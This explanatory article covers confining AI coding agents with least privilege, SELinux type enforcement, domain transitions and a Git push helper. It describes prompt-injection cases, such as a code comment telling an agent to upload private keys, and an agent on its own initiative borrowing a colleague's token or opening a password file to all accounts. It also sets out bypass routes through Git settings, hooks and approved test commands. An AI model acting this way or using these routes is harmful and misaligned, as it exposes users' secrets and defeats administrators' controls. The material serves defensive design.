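# Least-privilege confinement of AI agents performing open-ended tasks

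## What does least privilege mean for an AI agent?

Least privilege is the computer security principle that a program should have only the permissions its job requires, so that a fault in the program or an attack on it does as little harm as possible. Operating system designers developed it in the 1970s for machines shared by many people, and it now applies to AI agents too. An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools (a shell, files, a browser, online services) that chooses its own next action towards a goal. The model receives the goal as text and writes a command. A surrounding program runs the command and returns the output as text, and the loop repeats until the model outputs a message that the job is finished. In an open-ended task, the steps and the resources they need become clear only during the work, so nobody can write out the commands beforehand, and the right set of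 permissions is hard to specify.

The operating system treats an agent that a user starts from a shell like any other process of that user. On Linux, every process has a user identity, which it normally inherits from the process that started it. When a process tries to open a file, the kernel (the core of the operating system, through which programs reach files, devices and the network) checks that identity against the file's owner and permissions. So the agent can open any file its user can open, including those where other programs store passwords and access tokens, and it can connect to any address the user can reach. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* likewise notes that coding agents run command-line tools with all the permissions of the user.

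### What one task needs and what the agent holds

A user asks a coding agent on a Linux workstation to fix a failing test in one project and push the change (send it to the server where the team keeps its code). The project's directory is the agent's workspace, the directory tree where it is expected to work.

| Resource | What the task needs | What the agent holds |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Read and write in one project | Read and write in all the user's projects |
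| Programs | A compiler or interpreter, the test runner, Git | Every program the user can run |
| Credentials | One that can push to this repository | All private keys in the user's `.ssh` directory, tokens in other projects, the browser's saved logins |
| Network | The code server, perhaps a package index | Any address the workstation can reach |
| Personal data | None | Mail, documents, browsing history |
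| Settings | Read a few, such as Git's | Write to all the user's own, including the shell's start-up file |

The last row is riskier than it looks because a shell runs its start-up file automatically. A line that the agent adds there will also run in later sessions that have nothing to do with the agent. NVIDIA also warns about the settings files of Git and the download tool curl, where a changed address can redirect sensitive data to an attacker's server.

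Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), gave the principle its standard wording: every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". It was one of eight design principles they offered because nobody knew how to build a system without flaws. They recommended it mainly because it limits the damage from "an accident or error". It also leaves an investigator with fewer programs to examine when a permission may have been misused. In the running example, if other projects' files are damaged, the investigator can rule out an agent that could never write to them.

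Least privilege also limits how long an agent holds a right. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) restates the principle for agents and adds that extra rights for one action should lapse as soon as that action is over. The coding agent needs its push credential only for a few seconds at the end, not during the hour in which it runs half-finished code.

A set of permissions can include one the agent doesn't need (an over-grant) or omit one it does need (an under-grant). Under-grants are noticed sooner. If the agent lacks access to the code server, the push fails and the user hears about it within minutes, whereas a needless right to read the user's mail produces no symptom. Saltzer and Schroeder based another of their principles, fail-safe defaults, on this difference. A system should start from no access and add permissions, because a mistake then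 tends to show up as a refusal. A system that starts from full access, as the agent in the table does, and lists exceptions tends to fail by letting something through, and ordinary use may never reveal it.

### Who checks, and who may change the rules

In access control, a subject is whatever makes a request, usually a process. An object is what the request is for, such as a file or a network socket, and an operation is an action on the object, such as read, write or execute. The textbook chapter *Access Control Fundamentals* sets these out in a matrix, an idea it credits to the computer scientist Butler Lampson. Each subject has a row, each object has a column, and each cell holds the operations the subject may perform on the object. Formally, the cell is *ops(s, o)*, a subset of all operations. The row for a process lists everything it can do. Least privilege means that this row contains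 only the operations the process needs for its job.

The matrix needs a mechanism to enforce it. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, called this mechanism the reference monitor. It checks every access by a running program, including the kind of access, against what the subject's authorisation permits. Anderson required the mechanism to be tamper-proof, to run on every access, and to be small enough for people to analyse and test. He insisted on small size because operating systems of the day ran to 100,000 instructions or more, much of it with unrestricted access to memory, and he thought it virtually impossible to validate them whole.

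However, a reference monitor enforces only what the matrix contains. When the coding agent tries to read its user's private keys, the Linux kernel checks the request, finds that the process belongs to the keys' owner, and correctly allows it. The fault is in the agent's row of the matrix, which grants access to the keys.

The user might try to reduce the agent's access with ordinary file permissions, but the agent can restore it. Suppose the user removes all access to a private key they own, including their own access. The agent runs under the user's identity, and a file's owner can always change its permissions, so the agent can restore access with one command. Linux file permissions are an example of discretionary access control, in which a file's owner, or a program acting for the owner, can change the access rules.

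An agent can also loosen permissions for others without any ill intent. Suppose the failing test starts a small web service under a separate account, and the service cannot read a configuration file because the file contains a database password and only the user may open it. The agent reads the error message and makes the file readable to every account on the machine, and the test then passes. The agent diagnosed the problem correctly, but every program on the workstation can now read the password, and the permissions will stay that way after the agent exits.

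The same command has less effect under mandatory access control, where an administrator's policy sets the access rules and neither the confined program nor its user can loosen them. The policy labels processes and files, and specifies what processes with a given label may do to files with a given label. On Linux, a request has to pass both this check and the ordinary permission check. If no rule lets the web service read files with the password's label, the kernel refuses the read even after the agent has changed the file's ordinary permissions. The drawback is that the test keeps failing, and the agent has to find another repair or report that it can't find one.

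According to *Access Control Fundamentals*, discretionary control works tolerably well as long as every process behaves benignly, but when some process may not, even predicting the outcome is hard. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrate this with a user called O'Hara and a file X. To learn whether O'Hara could ever read X, one must ask whether he has access now, whether he can change who has access, whether he can change who may change it, and so on. For systems in which a single operation both creates a file and grants rights to it, no general procedure can answer the question, according to the textbook chapter. A mandatory policy avoids this chain of questions only if it completely prevents ordinary processes from changing the rules. On a workstation where the user can become administrator without a password, so can the agent, which could then rewrite the policy unless the policy blocks that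 route too.

### Injection, error and initiative

Agents take unwanted actions for at least three reasons, and it is worth keeping them apart because people often discuss only the first.

Prompt injection is text in material the agent reads that the model follows as if it were an instruction. A model receives both its user's request and a file's contents as text, with no hard boundary between commands and data. Zhang and colleagues compare this with older attacks in which a computer ran data as code. In their example, a travel agent queries a flight-search tool that an attacker controls. The search result contains an instruction to authorise a $500 payment, which an undefended agent may follow. For coding agents, NVIDIA lists malicious repositories, pull requests (changes that outsiders propose), Git histories and the instruction files that agents load at the start of a session as possible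 sources of injection. In the running example, a comment beside the failing test could tell the agent to upload the user's private keys "for debugging".

An agent can cause damage by mistake, without any attacker. It might get a path wrong while clearing out a project's old build files and delete a neighbouring project. Saltzer and Schroeder had this kind of case in mind when they wrote of accidents, but security guidance for agents can easily leave it out. NVIDIA's guidance, for example, treats indirect prompt injection as the primary threat and leaves the user to deal with inaccurate output.

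The remaining case is a step that the model takes on its own initiative to finish the task. Suppose the code server rejects a push because the agent's credential does not cover that branch. The agent searches the disk, finds a colleague's access token in another project, and pushes with that. The agent was not following hostile text, and the command did what the agent intended. The user wanted the change pushed, but not with a colleague's token. The password file that the agent opened to every account is another example.

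The three call for quite different remedies inside the model. Training a model to ignore instructions in files does not stop it from mistaking a path, and a model that never mistook a path might still borrow the token. A limit enforced outside the model applies regardless of the reason for the command. The agent can reach the private key or the neighbouring project only through the kernel, which allows or denies each request based on the subject, the object and the operation. The kernel does not enforce a prompt instruction never to touch the `.ssh` directory. That instruction is only text, which the model may misread or later text may override.

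Limits on an agent must be enforced outside the agent program as well as outside the model. Many agents check each command against a list of approved ones before running it. NVIDIA points out that the agent program can examine a command and its arguments beforehand, but can't see or control what the command does once it is running. A coding agent routinely writes code and then executes it, so it could write a test that opens a private key and then run the approved test command, which would pass the check. An operating-system limit also covers the test process, regardless of how it was started.

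However, an external limit cannot distinguish good from bad uses of a permission that the task needs. The coding agent must be able to write to the project, so it can delete the failing test instead of fixing the bug. Two older problems also concern harm done with permissions that a program has a legitimate reason to hold.

### The confused deputy and the confinement problem

Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. It also let users name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it. Hardy argues that the compiler held authority from both its operators and its user, but could not specify which authority it was using for a given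 write. Restricting its permission to the statistics file would have protected the billing records, but Hardy warns that a user could then have named the statistics file. His remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. The compiler would write debugging output only through a reference supplied by the user, and a user without access to the billing file would have no reference to it. An agent is in the compiler's position whenever it acts on a stranger's text with its user's authority. If a bug report contains a request to attach a "log" whose path leads to a private key, the kernel can detect only that the user's process is reading the user's file.

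In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) used "confinement" in a narrower sense than the everyday one, to mean letting a program work on a customer's private data while ensuring that it passes the data to nobody else. He noted that a leak generally leaves no sign, whereas a program that does its job badly leaves wrong results as evidence. Data can escape through files, messages, the bill for the service, and covert channels, which were never intended for communication. For example, a program can signal to an accomplice by varying how heavily it loads the machine. Cutting the program off from every other program would stop the leaks, but Lampson thought that impractical. He proposed a weaker rule, that if a confined program calls another that the customer does not trust, the same confinement must extend to the second. For the coding agent, this means that the test runner and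 everything it starts need limits too. The push is harder to confine because it is what Lampson called a legitimate channel, one the job requires, and a commit can carry a copied password as easily as a bug fix. Least privilege can keep the password out of the agent's reach, but not the project's own source code, which the agent has to read and could push to any repository that its credential and network access allow.

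## How does type enforcement decide what a process may read, write or execute?

Type enforcement is a form of mandatory access control based on labels. The label of a running process is called its domain, and the label of a file, directory, network port or other object is called its type. The policy is a table of what each domain may do to each type, and the kernel refuses anything not in the table. The policy can therefore give two processes of the same user different rights, such as letting the user's shell read the private keys in the `.ssh` directory but not a coding agent started from that shell.

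The main implementation on Linux is SELinux (Security-Enhanced Linux), which is part of the kernel. Its access rules apply to labels rather than individual programs or files. In an example from Gentoo Wiki's *SELinux/Type enforcement*, one rule lets processes labelled `user_t` execute any regular file labelled `bin_t`, a label used for system programs. All processes with the same label (a domain) share a row in the access matrix, and all objects with the same label (a type) share a column, so a disk with a million files needs far fewer than a million rules.

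Boebert and Kain proposed type enforcement in 1985, when mandatory controls mostly compared a person's clearance with a document's classification. Loscocco and Smalley, in *Integrating Flexible Support for Security Policies into the Linux Operating System*, argue that such controls serve least privilege poorly because they do not tie a process's rights to the code it runs. In the 1990s, Domain and Type Enforcement adapted type enforcement to Unix and gave it a more readable policy language. Meanwhile, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and Secure Computing Corporation built two prototypes, DTMach and DTOS. According to NSA's *SELinux Documentation*, they then worked with the University of Utah to move the design to a research operating system, where it became known as Flask, and NSA built Flask into Linux. NSA released the result, SELinux, in December 2000.

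### One file access, step by step

Suppose a comment in the source code contains a prompt injection, and the coding agent responds by running `cat` on one of the user's private keys. Both the agent and `cat` run in a domain called `agent_t`, and the key has the type `private_key_t`.

1. `cat` makes a system call, a program's request to the kernel, asking to open the file for reading.
2. The kernel makes the ordinary permission check. The process runs as the key's owner, so the check passes. If it failed, the kernel would stop there.
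3. The kernel calls a hook, a function that a security module such as SELinux supplies and that the kernel runs before sensitive operations. The SELinux function translates the request into a permission called `read`.
4. The function collects the process's domain, the file's type and the file's class. The class is the kind of object, such as a regular file, a directory or a TCP socket.
5. It looks these up in a cache of earlier decisions, which ImperialViolet (2009) describes as a map from subject, object and class to the set of allowed permissions. If the cache has no entry, the security server (the part of SELinux that holds the policy) computes the set from the rules.
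6. The set does not contain `read`. The kernel returns an error, `cat` prints "Permission denied", and a log entry records the refusal.

The log entry looks roughly like this, with the time and some numbers left out:

```
type=AVC avc: denied { read } comm="cat" name="id_ed25519"
  scontext=user_u:user_r:agent_t:s0
  tcontext=user_u:object_r:private_key_t:s0 tclass=file
```

The two long strings are the full labels of the process and the file. Each has four fields: an SELinux user, a role, a type and a security level. Type enforcement uses only the type.

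An investigator can't treat the log as a full record of what an agent tried. Red Hat's *Getting started with SELinux* notes that SELinux logs nothing when the ordinary permission check has already refused the request. A policy can also contain `dontaudit` rules, which suppress the log entry but not the refusal. Red Hat's *Fixing Problems* explains that programs and libraries often probe for more access than they need, and that these rules keep harmless probes from filling the log. Successful accesses normally leave no entry.

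The agent has even less information, since both checks can produce the same error message. It may conclude that the file's ordinary permissions are wrong and try to change them. SELinux also denies that attempt, because changing permissions requires `setattr`, which `agent_t` does not have for private keys.

The kernel checks permissions when a process opens a file and again at each read and write. *Implementing SELinux as a Linux Security Module* (Smalley, Vance and Salamon, 2001) describes the hook that makes the later checks, which let an administrator withdraw access from a process that already has the file open. However, a process can also map a file into its memory and then read it without further system calls, and the paper reports that SELinux could not yet withdraw that kind of access.

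An agent might also get round its limits by asking a more privileged program to act for it. Some programs guard against this by consulting the same policy. GitHub's *Introduction to SELinux* (2023) explains that the only security server is in the kernel, but ordinary programs can query it about the resources they control. Red Hat gives the example of systemd, which starts and stops services on many Linux systems. When a process asks systemd to start a service, systemd looks up the labels of the caller and the service's configuration file and checks whether the policy allows the request. A program without such a check is still a confused deputy, in Hardy's sense, and the remaining defence is to deny `agent_t` permission to connect to it.

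### Allow rules and default denial

An allow rule has this form, with the domain first and the operations last:

```
allow domain type:class { permissions };
```

The class matters because one type can label objects of several kinds. A rule for `bin_t:file` covers programs, and a separate rule for `bin_t:dir` covers the directories that hold them.

The set of permissions that domain *d* has on objects of type *t* and class *c*, written *A(d, t, c)*, is the union of the permissions in all the allow rules that match *d*, *t* and *c*. A request for a set of permissions *R* passes only if *R* ⊆ *A(d, t, c)*. If no rule matches, *A(d, t, c)* is empty and the request is denied, without any rule that forbids it. For example, if the browser's saved logins have a type that no rule for `agent_t` mentions, the agent cannot read them, even if the policy's author never thought about them. Saltzer and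 Schroeder called this principle of denying access by default "fail-safe defaults".

A small policy for the coding agent might begin as follows. Text after a `#` is a comment.

```
type agent_t;         # the running agent
type agent_exec_t;    # the agent program on disk
type project_t;       # files in the project
type private_key_t;   # the user's private keys
type bin_t;           # Git, compilers, interpreters

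# Start the agent program, but never modify it
allow agent_t agent_exec_t:file { entrypoint open read map execute getattr };

# Work on the project
allow agent_t project_t:dir  { open read search write add_name remove_name
                               create rmdir getattr };
allow agent_t project_t:file { open read write append create rename unlink
                               getattr };

# Run system programs
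allow agent_t bin_t:dir  { search getattr };
allow agent_t bin_t:file { open read map execute execute_no_trans getattr };

# Connect to web ports
allow agent_t self:tcp_socket { create connect read write };
allow agent_t http_port_t:tcp_socket name_connect;
```

The `getattr` permission lets a process see a file's size and date, `map` lets it load the file into memory, and `self` stands for the agent's own domain. `execute_no_trans` lets the agent run a program without changing domain, and `entrypoint` marks the agent program as a file that a process may run to enter `agent_t`.

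No allow rule mentions `private_key_t`, and that alone denies the agent access to the keys. The push credential would need its own type and a rule that lets the agent read it. A working policy would also need rules for shared libraries, temporary files, network name lookups, and the directories above the project. SELinux Policy Editor's *Meaning of permissions in SELinux(Ver 1)* notes that a process needs `search` permission on every directory along a path, so a missing rule for `/home` would block the whole project. With those rules in place, the policy gives the following results.

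| What a process in `agent_t` attempts | Ordinary permission check | SELinux allow rules | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read or edit a source file in the project | Passes | Pass | Succeeds |
| Run Git | Passes | Pass | Succeeds |
| Connect to a web server on port 443 | None applies | Pass | Succeeds |
| Run a compiled test program in the project | Passes | No `execute` on `project_t` | Fails |
| Read a private key | Passes | No rule for `private_key_t` | Fails |
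| Make a private key readable to every account | Passes | No rule for `private_key_t` | Fails |
| As root, overwrite Git's program file | Passes | No `write` on `bin_t` | Fails |
| As root, read the user's private key | Fails, because `agent_t` lacks `dac_override` | No rule for `private_key_t` | Fails |

Root, the Linux administrator account, normally bypasses file permissions. Under SELinux, a root process needs the `dac_override` permission to do this, and the policy does not grant it to `agent_t`. A root process in that domain therefore has no special access to another user's key. Root owns Git's program file, so the ordinary permission check lets root overwrite it, but SELinux blocks the write because no rule allows it. Android Open Source Project's *SELinux concepts* gives a similar example from phones, where software typically has to run as root to write directly to storage devices.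 With SELinux, a root process can write only to devices whose labels appear in the rules for its domain.

A process also needs permission to put SELinux into permissive mode, in which it logs violations without preventing them, or to load a different policy. No rule grants `agent_t` these permissions, so an agent with password-free administrator access cannot switch SELinux off or rewrite its rules, as long as its process stays in `agent_t` when it becomes root.

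### Why the permissions are so narrow

Type enforcement divides access more finely than ordinary Linux permissions, which distinguish only reading, writing and executing. Gentoo Wiki lists 21 permissions for regular files, and newer kernels have added more. Loscocco and Smalley explain that Flask defines a separate permission for each service the kernel offers, and that a service involving two objects requires a permission on each. To delete a file, a process needs `remove_name` on the directory and `unlink` on the file. An administrator can therefore let an agent delete files from a shared directory while protecting particular files in it.

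Because `write` and `append` are separate permissions, an administrator who wants a trustworthy log of an agent's commands could give the log file its own type and grant `agent_t` only `append`. The agent could then add entries but not alter earlier ones. If a process opens the file for appending and then tries to switch off the append setting, a check described by Smalley and colleagues requires `write` permission. The policy must also withhold `unlink` and `rename`, or the agent could delete or rename the log and start a clean one.

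The `create` permission is separate from `write` because a new file can have effects that an edit to an existing file does not. Many programs load every file they find in a settings directory. An agent with `write` but not `create` there could correct an existing setting, but could not add a new file for another program to load. To create a file, the agent needs `search` and `add_name` on the directory and `create` on the new file, and the policy must allow files of that type on that file system.

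Because `execute` and `write` are separate permissions, a policy can let a process edit files in a directory without letting it run them as programs. The sketch does this for the project directory, but the restriction is weaker than it looks. If the agent writes a Python test and runs `python3 test.py`, the kernel executes the Python interpreter, which has the type `bin_t`. The interpreter only reads the test file, which the policy allows. Withholding `execute` would therefore stop a compiled test but not a Python test that did the same thing, so it adds little protection in a Python project and would be an under-grant in a C project.

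To open an outgoing connection, a process needs the `connect` permission on its own socket and `name_connect` on the port. Ports have labels, so the policy can allow web ports and deny the port for sending mail. But because a port number does not identify a machine, the rule that lets the agent reach the code server on port 443 also lets it reach an attacker's server on port 443, unless a firewall or another control restricts the destination.

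### Neverallow rules

According to the Gentoo Wiki, each allow rule stands by itself, so if one rule grants an access, the other allow rules cannot block it. A careless addition can therefore undo a restriction that the policy's original author assumed would hold. This risk grows with the policy's size. *Machine Learning-Based Security Policy Analysis* (Jain, Sum and colleagues, 2025) describes SELinux policies as often running to thousands of statements that are slow to write and risky to modify.

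A neverallow rule states an access that no allow rule may grant:

```
neverallow agent_t private_key_t:file *;
```

The asterisk stands for every permission. Suppose an administrator later wants the agent to read the user's settings. SELinux lets policy authors group types under a shared name called an attribute, and in this policy the attribute `home_files` covers everything in the home directory. The administrator adds `allow agent_t home_files:file { open read };`. The group includes `private_key_t`, though the new line does not mention it. When the compiler expands the attribute, it finds the conflict with the neverallow rule and stops, so the kernel never loads the new rule.

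Neverallow limits what policy writers can permit, but it adds no protection while the agent is running, when default denial already covers the keys. An administrator can also skip the check, as *cil access vector rules*, a reference page for one of SELinux's policy languages, documents a compiler option that disables these rules. The rule also doesn't help if someone copies a key into a file with a different type, because it applies to the label and not to the key itself.

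### Keeping two agents apart with categories

The policy so far has only one type for project files. If the user runs two agents on two projects, both agents are in `agent_t` and both sets of files have the type `project_t`, so each agent can read and change the other's work. An administrator could define a new domain and type for every project, but would then have to change the policy each time somebody started a new project.

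SELinux can separate the agents with categories, which are numbered tags in the level field of a label. The program that launches the agents might give one agent and its project files the level `s0:c12,c87`, and the other agent and its files `s0:c12,c301`. A process can access an object only if the allow rules permit it and the process has every category the object has. The agent with categories 12 and 87 cannot open a file with categories 12 and 301, because it lacks 301. Both agents can still run Git, because its program file has no categories.

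Policies commonly provide 1,024 categories. If each agent gets a pair, the number of distinct pairs is

1,024 × 1,023 ÷ 2 = 523,776.

Giving each agent a single category would separate only 1,024 agents. Agents with different pairs remain separated even if the pairs share a category, because a set can contain another of the same size only if the two are identical. A launcher that mixed set sizes would lose this guarantee, since an agent with categories 12, 87 and 301 could read the files of both agents in the example. The launcher also has to track which pairs are in use. If it chose pairs at random without checking, the chance that at least two agents had the same pair would reach one half at about 850 agents.

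Categories do not protect objects that have none. If `agent_t` may write to a shared temporary directory whose files carry no categories, one agent can leave text there for another to read, and a prompt injection could spread between projects this way. New files normally take the categories of the agent that creates them, which reduces the risk, but existing files keep their labels.

### Labels compared with path names

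AppArmor, another mandatory access control system for Linux, identifies files by path. A rule might allow a process to read and write files under `/home/ana/project/`. The SELinux Notebook notes that AppArmor therefore does not need a labelled file system. SELinux and AppArmor can make different access decisions when a file is renamed or has more than one name.

Suppose the user moves a private key into the project directory by mistake. SELinux stores a file's label with the file, and a move within one file system leaves the label unchanged. The key keeps the type `private_key_t`, so the agent still cannot read it. Under AppArmor, the agent can read the key because it is now inside the project path. SELinux's behaviour is a nuisance when the user moves a specification from the downloads folder into the project for the agent to read. The file keeps its old type until somebody relabels it.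 The agent cannot do this, because relabelling requires `relabelfrom` permission on the old type and `relabelto` permission on the new one.

A hard link is a second name for the same file. SELinux attaches the label to the file, so the result is the same whichever name a process uses. Under AppArmor, the result depends on the name. AppArmor restricts the links that a confined program may make, but if another program has linked the key into the project, the agent can read it there. Bind mounts, which make one directory appear in several places, can also give files extra paths. Red Hat lists avoiding this ambiguity as an advantage of labels. Labels are therefore better for protecting a file that should stay secret wherever it appears.

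New files are simpler to handle under path rules. A pattern that covers the project directory also covers files added later, and a rule can protect the shell's start-up file by name before the file exists. In SELinux, as Loscocco and Smalley describe, a new file gets the type of its parent directory by default, but the policy can choose another type based on the creator's domain, the directory's type and the kind of file. A file that the agent creates in the project therefore becomes `project_t` by default. *Linux Security Module Development*, in the Linux kernel documentation, describes a hook that sets the label as the file is created, so that no unlabelled file exists even briefly. Copying also creates a new file, so if the user copies a private key into the project instead of moving it, the copy will normally be `project_t`, and the agent can read it under either system.

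Path rules are also easier to write, because administrators already know where things are on their disks. To give an agent a different workspace, an administrator changes one line in AppArmor, but in SELinux they have to relabel a whole directory tree and make sure the old workspace no longer has the agent's type. This difference matters a lot for agents that move from project to project. Landlock, a Linux mechanism that lets a program restrict itself, also grants access by directory tree.

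### What the check leaves out

The kernel allows or denies each access based on the process's label, the object's label, the object's class and the requested permission. It does not use the user's request, the model's reason for the command, or the contents of the file.

Like any limit outside the model, type enforcement treats good and bad uses of a permission alike. The `unlink` permission that lets an agent delete an obsolete test also lets it delete a failing one. An allow rule also cannot depend on what else is happening. For example, according to the Gentoo Wiki, type enforcement cannot express a rule that lets one process stop another only while the other is writing a certain kind of file.

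Type enforcement also cannot judge what a file's content means. A project settings file that holds a database password has the type `project_t`, like any other project file, so the agent can read the password and commit it. Type enforcement can require data moving from one place to another to pass through a chosen program, an arrangement called an assured pipeline, but that program must then judge the content.

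The kernel can treat two uses differently only if someone has given them different labels before the access happens. For example, the user could give the project's tests a type that `agent_t` may read but not write or delete. This would stop the agent from deleting a failing test, but also from correcting a test that was wrong. Whoever assigned the label would therefore need to know in advance whether the task would require changing the tests.

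## What happens to an agent's permissions when it starts another program?

A program that an agent starts normally runs in the agent's own domain. To start a program on Linux, a process forks, which creates a near-copy of it, and the copy then uses the `execve` system call to replace the program it is running with the new one. Gentoo Wiki's *How does a process get into a certain context* explains that the copy inherits its parent's label and keeps it unless a policy rule changes it. If the coding agent in `agent_t` runs a test runner, and the test runner starts a shell, both run in `agent_t`.

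Having programs inherit the agent's permissions meets Lampson's requirement that confinement extend to any untrusted program that a confined program calls. However, everything the agent runs then has the same permissions. If a rule lets `agent_t` read the push credential, a half-finished test can read it too. SELinux can avoid this with a domain transition, which changes a process's domain when it executes a program. The policy can then let the program that pushes code read the credential and deny access to everything else the agent runs.

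*Concepts* (2006), a chapter of the textbook *SELinux by Example*, compares transitions with an older Linux mechanism, the setuid bit. Users change their passwords with `passwd`, which has to edit a file that only root may change. The setuid bit, a setting on the program file, makes `passwd` run as root no matter who starts it, so a bug in it can expose anything that root can reach. Under SELinux, `passwd` still runs as root but is confined to its own domain, `passwd_t`, which has access to the password file and little else.

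### The three permissions a transition needs

Suppose a process in domain *d* executes a program file of type *x* and should continue in domain *e*. As before, *A* stands for the set of permissions that the allow rules grant. A transition needs all three of these:

- `execute` ∈ *A(d, x, file)*, so that the old domain may execute the program file.
- `entrypoint` ∈ *A(e, x, file)*, so that the file is an entry point, a program file through which a process may enter the new domain.
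- `transition` ∈ *A(d, e, process)*, so that the old domain may change to the new one.

The `entrypoint` permission limits which programs a process can execute to enter a domain. Without it, a process allowed to enter the key-reading domain could do so by executing a shell and then run any command there. The `transition` permission limits which processes may enter. In the policy that the Gentoo Wiki examines, the SSH client's program file is an entry point to five domains. The wiki looks more closely at two of them, and each can be entered by a different calling process. The same program can therefore run with different permissions depending on which process started it.

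These permissions only allow a transition; a separate `type_transition` rule sets the default new domain for a given old domain and program type. The rule grants no access, as *Concepts* stresses, so `execve` normally fails if any of the three permissions is missing. A process can also request a domain explicitly before it calls `execve`. According to Apol's *Domain Transition Analysis*, the help page of a policy analysis tool, this requires the `setexec` permission, and the same three permissions still limit which domains the process can enter.

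The role in the process's label must also allow the new domain. A `role` statement lists the domains that may appear in a label with a given role, and `execve` fails if the new domain is not on the list. An administrator can use this to let only some users run a program, even when all users' shells run in the same domain.

SELinux also lets a process change its domain without executing a program, by calling `setcon`. The process needs the `setcurrent` permission on itself and the `dyntransition` permission to the new domain. Entry points offer no protection because no program file is involved, and *Concepts* advises against using `setcon` without a strong justification. The coding agent's policy should grant neither permission.

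### From the user's shell to the agent

The user's shell runs in `user_t`, which may read the private keys. These rules put the agent in `agent_t` when the user starts it:

```
allow user_t agent_exec_t:file { getattr open read execute };
allow agent_t agent_exec_t:file entrypoint;
allow user_t agent_t:process transition;
type_transition user_t agent_exec_t:process agent_t;
role user_r types agent_t;
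```

1. The shell forks. The copy is still in `user_t`.
2. The copy calls `execve` on the agent program. After the ordinary permission check, the kernel checks that `user_t` has `execute` on `agent_exec_t`. The old domain is the subject because the process has not changed yet.
3. The kernel finds the `type_transition` rule and works out the new label, which combines the role `user_r` with the domain `agent_t`. The `role` statement allows this combination.
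4. The kernel checks that `user_t` has `transition` to `agent_t`, and that `agent_t` has `entrypoint` on `agent_exec_t`.
5. The kernel loads the agent program, and the process continues in `agent_t`.

The process has the same user identity throughout. It cannot return to `user_t`, because no rule gives `agent_t` the `transition` permission for that domain.

All of this depends on the program file's label. If the user copies the agent program to their home directory, the copy gets a different type and the `type_transition` rule no longer matches. If users are allowed to run programs from their home directories, the agent then runs in `user_t` and can read the private keys. The user sees no error message, although `ps -Z`, which lists each process with its label, would show the wrong domain.

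### From the agent to the push helper

The program that pushes code can have a domain of its own, `push_t`. The policy gives the push credential the type `push_key_t` and the helper's program file the type `push_exec_t`:

```
allow agent_t push_exec_t:file { getattr open read execute };
allow push_t push_exec_t:file { entrypoint open read map execute getattr };
allow agent_t push_t:process transition;
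type_transition agent_t push_exec_t:process push_t;
role user_r types push_t;

allow push_t push_key_t:file { open read getattr };
```

The helper also needs rules that let it run Git and the SSH client, read the agent's commits, and connect to the code server. It doesn't need permission to write to the project.

When the agent runs the helper, a forked copy of the agent calls `execve` while still in `agent_t`. The kernel checks that `agent_t` may execute `push_exec_t`, selects `push_t` from the `type_transition` rule, and confirms the role. It then checks `transition` from `agent_t` to `push_t` and `entrypoint` from `push_t` to `push_exec_t`. Once running, the helper opens the key, which the kernel allows because `push_t` has `read` permission on `push_key_t`. Git and the SSH client inherit `push_t` from the helper, so they can use the key too, while the agent stays in `agent_t`.

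| What the agent attempts | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Run the helper | Succeeds, in `push_t` | The policy grants all three permissions |
| Read the key with `cat` | Fails | `cat` stays in `agent_t`, which has no rule for `push_key_t` |
| Request `push_t` for a shell | Fails | `push_t` has no `entrypoint` on the shell's type |
| Overwrite the helper's program file | Fails | `agent_t` has no `write` on `push_exec_t` |
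| Run a modified copy of the helper from the project | Fails | The copy has the type `project_t`, which `agent_t` may not execute |
| Read the key from the running helper with a debugger | Fails | `agent_t` has no `ptrace` on `push_t` |

The right to use the key now belongs to a program and lasts only while that program runs. A prompt-injected agent can still push bad code, but it cannot copy the key and send it to an attacker, who could otherwise use it long after the session ended.

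An administrator has to follow the chain of transitions to see how far an agent's influence extends. If `push_t` could enter a domain with wide access, a flaw in the helper might let the agent reach that domain. The command `sepolicy transition -s agent_t` lists the domains that `agent_t` can enter and their entry points. If the administrator also specifies a target domain, the command lists the paths from `agent_t` to that domain, according to the Linux manual page *sepolicy-transition(8)*.

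### Arguments, environment and configuration

The agent cannot change the helper's program file, but it chooses the helper's input. This can turn the helper into a confused deputy, which uses its own access to the key for the agent's purposes.

Suppose the administrator simply labels Git's program file `push_exec_t`. According to Git's *Setup and Config*, Git reads settings from system, user and repository files by default. The agent can write to the repository's file, `.git/config`, because it is inside the project. Git's *docs* warn that some settings and hook files can make Git run arbitrary shell commands. One setting, `core.sshCommand`, specifies the command Git uses to connect to a server. The agent could set it to a command that reads the key and sends it to an attacker. Git would run that command in `push_t`, and the kernel would allow the read.

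Hooks, which are programs that Git runs at certain points in its work, are another route. By default, Git runs them from a directory inside the repository. The agent can also change settings with Git's `-c` option, or name a connection command in the environment variable `GIT_SSH_COMMAND`. Git has a defence against repositories that belong to another user, but it doesn't help here because the agent and the helper run as the same user. Git accepts a few settings, such as `safe.directory`, only from sources outside the repository's own file, which Choo calls protected configuration in *Documentation: define protected configuration*. `core.sshCommand` isn't one of those settings, so Git also accepts it from `.git/config`.

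A safer helper is a small wrapper program that accepts only a branch name and the commits to push. It reads the server's address and the key's location from a settings file that `agent_t` cannot write. It refuses any branch name that does not match a fixed pattern, so the agent cannot pass Git an option in place of a name. If the wrapper also restricts pushes to one set repository, the agent cannot push a private project's source code to a public repository.

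The wrapper should build a new environment for Git instead of passing on the agent's. SELinux does part of this automatically. Android's *te macros*, a file of reusable policy rules, withholds the `noatsecure` permission when a process changes domain. The C library, which most Linux programs use, then starts the new program in a secure mode that restricts variables such as `LD_PRELOAD`, which a caller can use to make a program load extra code. As a second barrier, `push_t` cannot load a library from the project if it lacks `execute` permission on `project_t`. However, secure mode does not restrict `GIT_SSH_COMMAND`, because only Git uses that variable.

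That leaves the configuration inside the repository. The administrator could give `.git/config` and the hooks directory a type that the agent may read but not write. The agent could then not add a remote server or record which remote branch a local branch follows, because Git stores both in `.git/config`. The administrator would also have to find every other file that can make Git run a command.

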